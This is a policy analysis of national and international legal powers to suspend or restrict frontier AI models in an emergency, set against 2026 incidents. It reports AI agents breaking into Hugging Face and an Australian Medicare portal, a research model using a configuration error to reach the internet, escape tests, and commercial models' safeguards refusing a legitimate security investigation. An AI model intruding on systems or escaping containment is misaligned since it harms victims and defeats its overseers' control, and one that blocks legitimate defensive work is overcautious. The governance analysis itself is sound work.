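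Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). There is no sign that it has done so.

Article 93 is also awkward for a narrow request. The Commission can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised substantiated concern, but Article 93 does not expressly attach that condition to restricting or withdrawing the model. Turning off the tools for three days looks like reducing a risk, so this milder measure may need more preparation than removing the whole model. The Commission could argue that offering model X without tools is a restricted form of offering it, but no court has tested this.

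The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts. It can skip this step if the matter is too urgent, so it could legally issue an order within 72 hours. But the office may lack the staff to act that quickly. It employs about 125 people (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*), with 36 in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

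A company that only hosts somebody else's model is generally outside Article 93. National authorities can order firms to withdraw an AI system that presents a risk within at most 15 working days. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also lets national authorities give large cloud providers binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. But the NIS2 powers concern the security of the provider's own networks and services, so they may not apply when a customer uses rented computers to attack somebody else.

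### Direct orders to online platforms

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets up a crisis mechanism for the largest online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act defines a crisis as an extraordinary event that seriously threatens public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can order a company to assess whether its service contributes to the threat, prevent or limit any contribution, and report back. The order can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it once by up to three more. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

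The Commission addresses the company directly, so no member state needs to pass the order on, but the company chooses the measures. If the Commission told a platform to deal with the danger from a particular AI model, the platform could add a warning label instead of turning off the tools that use it. Article 36 covers an AI product only if it is part of a designated platform or search engine, so it might not cover a developer that sells its model to other businesses.

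The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36, so any estimate of how long the board would take to agree on a recommendation is a guess. The mechanism is still the closest European model for an AI emergency law, because it combines a defined crisis, a direct order and a time limit.

### China and the United Kingdom

The Chinese government could probably suspend a model's tools inside China faster than the Commission could in the EU. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. Officials can order a company that breaks the rules to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend its service. The Cybersecurity Law also lets authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council,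 China's cabinet.

Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. A dangerous model would trigger this duty only if it caused a reportable network incident. The authorities would then hear of it within hours, sooner than a Californian developer would normally have to report.

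These powers are broad, and a Chinese company has little chance of delaying an order in court. They are much less effective abroad, where copies of a Chinese open-weight model would keep running. The authorities can have connections from China to a foreign model blocked.

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers and cannot order changes. Existing network-security rules require large cloud providers to report significant incidents within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, was meant to extend such rules to data centres and let ministers direct regulated firms for reasons of national security.

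For model X, the government would probably need the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets it make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. Damage to welfare includes disruption to health services and communications, so an attack on hospital networks could qualify. Ministers must be satisfied that existing laws might be inadequate or too slow, and that the regulations are proportionate.

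The British government could make emergency regulations within a day. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, which is long enough for a 72-hour suspension. Anyone who breaks them can face a fine and up to three months in prison. The regulations could cover London-based Google DeepMind as well as British data centres. But the government did not use these powers even for COVID-19, and officials would have no precedent for an order about a model's tools.

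### The countries that make chips

Orders to chipmakers would not help within 72 hours, but they could matter if an emergency lasted for months.

The Netherlands is important because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Dutch law already requires ASML to get licences to export its advanced machines. In September 2025 the government also used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give itself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands, because it feared losing the company's production and knowledge. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November. An order to stop or slow a chip supplier could similarly cause shortages well outside AI.

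Taiwan could restrict TSMC's exports quickly through its licensing rules for strategic goods. In June 2025 it added China's Huawei and SMIC to the list of buyers that exporters need permission to supply. Exporting to certain destinations without a licence is punishable by up to five years in prison. For a broader measure, such as an order to stop making a type of chip, the president could issue an emergency decree with the cabinet's approval, but the legislature would have to confirm it within ten days. Chips are central to Taiwan's economy, so a decree against its largest company seems unlikely unless the danger is obvious.

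South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI processors need, and the government licenses exports of strategic goods and some chip technology. South Korea is also the only one of the three with a national AI law that lets the government order a company to stop or correct a violation. The law took effect in January 2026, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The government could use this power to suspend model X only if the developer had committed a violation, which it might not have done even if the model had become dangerous.

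### Could an international recommendation trigger a national order?

None of these AI laws gives legal effect to a recommendation from an international body. Officials could cite such a recommendation as evidence of danger. In the EU, it might lead the scientific panel to issue a warning, and in the United States, it might help justify a letter from the Commerce Department. But a government would still have to meet the conditions of its own law, and it could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason.

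Laws on UN sanctions show how a trigger could work. The US United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the president restrict economic relations and communications to carry out measures that the Security Council has decided. Britain's United Nations Act 1946 similarly lets the government make orders to carry out the Council's decisions. A recommendation would not be enough under either law. A Council decision to suspend a model might fit both laws, since Article 41 of the UN Charter mentions interrupting communications as well as trade. But the United States and China, which have the leading developers, could each veto such a decision.

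Public health also has a precedent for giving legal effect to advice. Under a rule that CDC adopted in 2017, a disease event could count as a public health emergency for federal quarantine if WHO's Director-General had declared a PHEIC or issued temporary recommendations about it. This definition helped determine when officials could detain a traveller who was infected but not yet contagious. WHO's advice could satisfy one of the conditions for detention, but American officials still decided whether the others were met and whether to detain the traveller.

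An AI law could copy this design. A recommendation to suspend model X's tools might count as sufficient evidence of an emergency for 72 hours, after which the government would need its own evidence. That would save time in the EU, where the evaluation is likely to take the most time. It would save less in the United States, where Commerce has already acted within its own department and a court is more likely to ask whether using a model is an export.

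### The powers compared

The speeds in the table are estimates of how soon an order could take effect, except for the American letter, which has a precedent.

| Jurisdiction | Information | Restricting a model | Chips or computing | Speed | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Defense Production Act | Commerce letter, for foreign users; legally doubtful | Commerce letters for chip exports; emergency economic powers if foreigners are involved | Hours | Export law: large fines or up to 20 years in prison |
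| California, New York, Illinois | Incident reports; audits in Illinois | No emergency power in these laws | None | Reports due in 24 hours to 15 days | California: up to $1 million; New York: up to $3 million |
| EU, AI Act | Article 91 requests; Article 92 evaluations | Article 93, for models on the EU market | None | Days if urgent, otherwise weeks or more | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
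| EU, Digital Services Act | Reports from platforms in a crisis | Platform chooses the measures | None | Untested | 6 percent of turnover |
| China | Inspections; incident reports within hours | Suspension of services in China | Broad control over domestic firms | Probably hours | Fines or loss of the right to operate |
| United Kingdom | Incident reports from cloud providers | Emergency regulations | Emergency regulations | About a day; never used | Fine or up to three months in prison |
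| Netherlands | EU powers | EU powers | Export licences; 1952 law on goods | Days | Criminal penalties for unlicensed exports |
| Taiwan | No specific power found | Emergency decree | Export licences; emergency decree | Days | Up to five years in prison for some exports |
| South Korea | AI law | Order to stop or correct a violation | Export licences | Days to weeks | 30 million won under the AI law |

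The largest gap is in powers over computing. Outside China, and perhaps Britain in an emergency, no government on the list has a clear and quick power to make a cloud provider suspend a domestic customer because of the model it is running. The American economic powers apply only where there is a foreign interest, and the AI Act is directed at the companies that provide models. If model X's developer refused to cooperate, or if somebody had stolen the model, officials might have to ask the cloud provider to act voluntarily.

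Few of the laws would help an international body that wanted a narrow restriction. The American order of June 2026 was fast but removed two models entirely, and the EU's milder measures require an evaluation. To keep model X available to hospitals while restricting it for everyone else, officials would need to have drafted exceptions beforehand. Only the Defense Production Act is designed to make a private firm keep supplying something, and nobody has tried it on a running model.

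The US government can act faster than any other on most of the leading models, and it can do so without consulting the countries that depend on them. The EU needed months to get access to test Mythos after the American export controls, The New Indian Express reported, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". National orders can therefore cause problems for an international regime as well as help enforce it. Washington could cut foreign hospitals off from model X, for example, even if the international body had asked only for the model's tools to be removed.

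## Who learned of the 2026 AI incidents first, and who acted?

A government cannot use any of these powers until it knows that something has gone wrong. Private companies were the first to learn of the main AI incidents of 2026. The US government seems to have heard about the largest one within days, but the Australian government did not learn for almost three months that an AI agent had been inside one of its websites.

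An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI was training or testing its agents and did not intend them to enter anyone else's systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into its systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it was or whose.

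OpenAI did not know either. Its technical report, published on 26 August, says the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating strange activity on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved. It warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

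| Date in 2026 | Who knew or was told | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff, from an alert | Investigated and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff, from a second alert | Took a compromised internal system offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face, law enforcement, then the public | Hugging Face ended the intrusion and disclosed it |
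| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff, from a third alert | Began another investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Linked the attack to OpenAI's agents; OpenAI stopped the tests |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI announced its part in the attack |
| By 23 July | The White House | Monitored the situation |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI | Shut down the main model and related versions |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI and outside reviewers published reports |

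How much OpenAI knew before the attack is disputed. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of what the agents were doing in early July, though the company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation on 9 September, claimed there was evidence that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July partly support him, since they show that some staff knew of the misbehaviour, but they do not show that anyone expected the agents to attack another company.

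METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) adds that they did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the problem. That date would matter for any reporting deadline that runs from discovery, since 27 June and 20 July are more than three weeks apart.

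The US government can hardly have known of OpenAI's role before 20 July, when OpenAI itself found out. An unnamed source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said the company had been in contact with the government since learning of the breach. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the contact but gave no date. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment that day. There is no sign that any government agency helped stop the attack.

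OpenAI needed nine days to shut down every version of the main model. It stopped the tests on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that all work involving that family of models was shut down. On 29 July the company shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. If a government had ordered a suspension on 20 July and asked for confirmation within 72 hours, OpenAI might have confirmed it in good faith while that version was still running.

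Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams wider access to its models (OpenAI, 2026). An emergency request that restricted models for everyone could have made Hugging Face's investigation even harder.

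### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI discovered its agent's intrusion into an Australian government website only by reviewing old records. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the access to July, but government documents confirm the June date.

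Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the portal, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct most of the sequence below, which is given in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew or was told | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Apparently nobody | The agent entered the portal |
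| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | Recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | Received OpenAI's email but did not notice it |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff | Found the email and began to assess it |
| 15 September | Agency executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | Confirmed the flaw; the agency took the portal offline |
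| 17 September | Gallagher's advisers | Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Joined the discussions |
| 22 September | Officials, in a technical briefing by OpenAI | Learned in detail what the agent had done |
| 24 September | The public | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach and a review |

OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the access, or 84 if one counts from 18 June. It seems not to have noticed the incident for the first 54 days, so a reporting law could not have helped much during that time. The company had recorded the incident by 12 August but took another 29 days to send the email. It was reviewing billions of past runs at the time, which may explain some of the delay. But it already knew which portal was involved and could have sent a short warning before finishing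 the review.

The government then added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office learned of it. An office for AI incidents, like the IHR's national focal points, could have passed OpenAI's email to the intelligence agency and the AI Safety Institute on the first day.

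Services Australia rated the impact as low, which also caused delays. The rating was reasonable for the harm done, since the portal held aggregate statistics and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. It was a less suitable guide to how widely to share the news, because the agent had done something its developer did not intend and might have done the same elsewhere.

Officials also had reasons to keep the breach quiet for a while. On 18 September they read that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents and promised to publish some cases within six business days. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about Medicare without the government's agreement. An international body that relied on governments for its information could therefore have waited first for OpenAI and then for Canberra.

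Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the use of a generic email address. His government set up a taskforce, and the inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Parliament held a hearing on the breach on 6 October. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

The first official account may have been too reassuring about the agent's contact with other websites. In September the deputy prime minister described its contact with three other sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before it turned to Medicare.

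### Other incidents and a shared contractor

OpenAI kept finding more cases in its review, and by 25 September it had notified dozens of organisations, including government bodies. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites press reports that the incidents affected the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Commerce also regulates AI firms, and had restricted Anthropic's models in June.

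By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It generally withholds the organisations' names and lets them decide whether to go public. This protects victims whose systems may still be vulnerable. But a government may hear about activity affecting its own websites and not about activity affecting hospitals and companies in its country, unless those organisations tell it.

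Other developers also had incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. Google and Meta had cases involving Irregular, an outside contractor that tests models for developers. These cases also became public only after a delay.

A contractor that tests models for several developers can repeat the same mistake in each developer's tests. It may also be the first to see that different companies' models are causing the same problem, but a confidentiality clause could prevent it from telling one client about another. Reporting laws for frontier developers might not apply to the contractor. An AI emergency regime would therefore need to cover test contractors as well as the developers, cloud providers and chipmakers that could restrict a model.

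### The pauses that companies chose

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work several times after the Hugging Face attack, and no authority is known to have required it to. OpenAI said in August that immediately after the incident it had paused research-cluster runs in which its frontier models could execute code, among other things. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven most of the attack.

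On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, on the latest models it meant to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring. Smaller training runs had resumed by late August, but the largest planned run remained on hold.

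In September, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found new flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed work on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

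OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so an international body relying on the pause could have gone three weeks without knowing it was over. Outsiders also could not easily check whether the restart was safe. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

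Anthropic also chose to pause some of its work in 2026. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department's order led to the suspension of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which were already in use. The senators who wrote to OpenAI in September wanted information. Hawley asked for documents, and Chris Van Hollen asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). That week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules.

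OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop training at short notice and bear the cost, which the company described as great, but weaker evidence that a developer would stop at someone else's request. OpenAI paused after its own agents had caused trouble, while under pressure from the press and later from Congress. It decided itself what to stop and when to resume.

### The US–China channel

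The first arrangement for governments to warn each other about AI incidents came out of a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same, though the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

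InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, points out that the announcement gave no start date for the channel and did not define which incidents would justify a message or what the message would contain. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China were establishing the channel so that each could promptly warn the other, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

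Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. There is no sign that the channel was ready for use by late November, or that either government had used it.

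The purpose of the US-China channel will depend on which incidents trigger its use. The technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. That would cover cases like the Medicare breach, but OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations, so officials might receive many minor warnings. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would have excluded the Medicare breach and possibly the Hugging Face attack.

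A warning would be most valuable when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. Quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. The best evidence would be the developer's records of what it had told the agents to do. Without those records, a government could deny responsibility but would have little to support the denial.

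### What a government could say before the firm has told it

Suppose OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health portal on 19 June and OpenAI had found out in August, as it did in the Medicare case. Until then, the US government could not have warned China, because nobody in the United States would have known. For the next 29 days, the government could have warned China only if OpenAI had told it about the incident. Triolo similarly says that both countries first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents.

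China might have noticed the intrusion itself. It could then have sent the time of the attack, the system affected and the technical traces, and asked whether an American company was testing agents then. Such a question may be a more realistic use of the channel than a warning, since the victim of an attack often knows about it first, as Hugging Face did in July.

The US government would then have had to ask its developers. A reply that none of them recognised the attack would have been only slightly useful. If officials had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI might honestly have answered that it knew of no connection. A more useful reply would list the companies officials had asked, describe what each had checked and give a date for the next update.

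Once the developer has reported to its government, the notice could also include which model was involved, what the agent had been doing and whether the developer had stopped it. Governments would probably leave some of this out, because details that help the victim repair its systems could also help a rival attack others or learn what an unreleased model can do.

A deadline for governments would not solve the problem if it started only when they assessed an incident. The IHR's 24-hour rule works this way. If it had covered the Medicare breach, the 24 hours might have started on 15 September, when Services Australia confirmed the flaw. Australia could then have complied by giving notice on 16 September, 89 days after the agent entered the portal.

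OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach directly, and it is not known whether the company told the US government first. A direct warning can reach the victim faster than one sent through another government. But an American developer might hesitate to send a Chinese ministry details of a security flaw without asking the US government, and the ministry might not believe the warning.

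## Should emergency recommendations be addressed to AI firms directly?

OpenAI itself told an Australian agency about the Medicare breach. An international body could also address AI firms directly, or it could advise only states, as WHO mostly does, and rely on them to have emergency powers ready. It could also advise states and firms at the same time, or secure commitments from firms beforehand through contracts or licences. Alternatively, the firms could agree among themselves when to stop, without an international body.

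### Proposals for an AI emergency

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, recommends a joint emergency response that could include halting a model's deployment. The proposal is based on the IHR's Emergency Committee and gives the United Nations the central role.

Such a body would have to decide which incidents deserve its attention. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for sorting incidents into those that need international coordination, those that call only for an alert, and those that other countries can ignore. Some events, such as a model helping someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's parameters or a developer's loss of control, go straight into the highest category, much as a single case of smallpox does under the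 IHR. When the researchers tried the criteria on ten documented incidents, five needed coordination, two called for an alert and three needed no international response.

A developer may notice that someone has copied its model but not know what the thief does next. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's reporting law covers the theft of model parameters only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer could therefore know about a theft within hours, while the state might not hear of it until it caused harm. A body that could talk to developers might hear earlier.

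### Advice to states, with powers prepared

The idea of working only through states goes back to Robert Trager and colleagues' *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which proposed an international organisation to certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Member states would refuse imports of goods made with AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could stop selling it chips. Governments would therefore have a commercial reason to control their firms before an emergency. Certification could include a drill to test whether officials can get a model's tools switched off overnight.

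The best argument for addressing recommendations to states is that only a state can compel an unwilling firm to comply. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes the domestic part of such a system, in which companies would report incidents promptly and a government agency would coordinate emergency containment where necessary. The paper borrows from American rules on nuclear power, dangerous germs and air accidents.

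Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for stronger domestic powers in June 2026, writing that the government should be able to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's plan would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. On 30 November Amodei added a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported.

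Linking these domestic powers to an international recommendation would be a small step, but no published proposal seems to do so. The American powers may be hard to secure. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects President Trump to resist binding rules. After the November elections, the Democrats have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so a bill would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reports and "kill switches" might attract that many.

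### Advice to states and firms together

Nobody appears to advocate this design for AI, so we construct the case for it here. Its main advantage is speed. Suppose a recommendation takes 12 hours to get from a government's contact point to the right ministry, the ministry takes 24 hours to issue an order, and the developer takes 6 hours to carry it out. The tools then stay on for 42 of the 72 hours. If the body also writes to the developer, a willing developer can switch them off after 6 hours, and the government can still order an unwilling one to do so.

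A developer that receives a recommendation directly can also correct a mistake in it before anyone acts on it. The issuing body might name the wrong version of a model, or one that a hospital depends on, and a ministry would probably pass the error on.

Some of the necessary work falls to firms even when recommendations are addressed to states, because a government can order a corrective update but only the company can write it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, lists coordinated corrective updates and cross-border safety notifications among the practical forms of cooperation.

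WHO's appeals to airlines are not known to have restored any route, but WHO was asking the airlines to lose money for months, whereas this request would last three days.

### Contracts and licences signed beforehand

Two of the companies concerned, OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed licensing in May 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that he favoured an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. Microsoft proposed something similar and wanted it to cover data centres as well. Both proposals were for national licences. Nobody seems to have argued for an emergency contract between AI firms and an international body, so the case for one again has to be constructed.

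A contract would settle in advance the details that would otherwise take up the first day of an emergency, such as who confirms that the tools are off and who pays for the losses. It could also require developers to include a right of suspension in their customer contracts, as O'Brien and colleagues advise.

Getting firms to sign would be difficult. WHO has virus samples to offer and the Seabed Authority has minerals, but an AI body would own nothing that a developer needs. Governments could give it some influence by buying AI services only from firms that had signed. Insurers could also ask firms to sign.

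### How firms have kept earlier promises

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed a set of commitments on frontier AI, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that said at what level it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. This is the closest that firms have come to promising to stop. However, each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it, and no international body can invoke the promise.

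Compliance was partial. METR counted 12 published frameworks among about 20 signatories in 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing its safety tests. Google published more information some weeks after the release and said it had kept its promise.

The frameworks were often vague. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended them as quick first versions that companies could improve with experience. That is a fair defence of a safety policy, but it is less useful in an emergency, when officials need to know whether the company will act immediately.

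In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima code. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a questionnaire for companies to report how they apply it. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them, so they are evidence of little more than firms' willingness to describe their practices.

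The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter because the AI Act backs it. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains, the code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took much longer than that to warn Services Australia of the Medicare breach. Most of the large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

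### Coordination among firms

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that AI developers pause together when a test finds a dangerous ability. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that if a model fails the test, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. They then investigate the ability, find a way to make it safe, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. In the loosest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In stricter versions, the developers sign an agreement with each other, or each signs a contract with the same auditor.

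Amodei made the best-known recent proposal in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" of 12 September 2026. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, with the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would later seek an agreement with authoritarian states. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, the limits could be checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computers unaided would need certain safety certificates before work on it continued.

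The case for leaving this to firms is that they understand the models and can act without waiting for a legislature. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that passing laws takes time and that companies should work together in the meantime. Some legislators agree. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

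The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the number at 1,224 employees and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Nobody who signed it promised to pause, and the request suggests that many people inside the companies doubt that a private pact would be enough.

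Anthropic, and then OpenAI, already tried the first step of Amodei's plan by making commitments to the evaluators. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that neither company has given the evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect its intellectual property.

### Consent and the home state

Firms have no vote in a treaty, so they could object that they never agreed to take instructions from an international body. This objection matters little if the body advises only states, because companies already obey many national laws they did not choose. A request sent directly to a firm doesn't require its consent either, as long as the firm may refuse. For example, WHO did not need Royal Air Maroc's permission to ask it to keep flying.

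A contract or private pact has the consent of the firms that sign it, but not of other firms or the signatories' customers. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, arguing that it would make their subscriptions less valuable. A hospital that lost access to an AI tool would have a much stronger complaint. A body that consulted large users when drafting its standard terms would avoid some of these disputes.

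A government may also forbid its firms to comply. This is a real danger because the two governments that matter most have both rejected a slowdown. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese paper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back.

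Still, a government can disapprove of a pause without outlawing it, and a company is normally free to stop selling a feature. To prevent that, the US government would need something like an order under the Defense Production Act that made the developer keep supplying it. Rules China adopted in 2021 let its commerce ministry forbid companies to comply with foreign measures it considers unjustified, though it is unclear whether the rules would cover a recommendation from a body that China had joined.

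No design can overcome a home state that is determined to stop its firm from acting. If advice goes only to states, that state will ignore it. A contract would have to release the firm from any obligation its own law forbids it to meet, and a private pact would have to do the same for its members. Direct advice has the small advantage that the firm can tell the body its government has forbidden it to act, so other countries would know to protect their own networks. Trager and colleagues would respond to the obstruction with trade restrictions, but few countries could realistically refuse everything made with American or Chinese AI.

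### Competition law

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm, but they condemn a plain agreement to restrict output without doing so. A joint pause by AI firms closely resembles such an agreement. Felstead notes that safety may be no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

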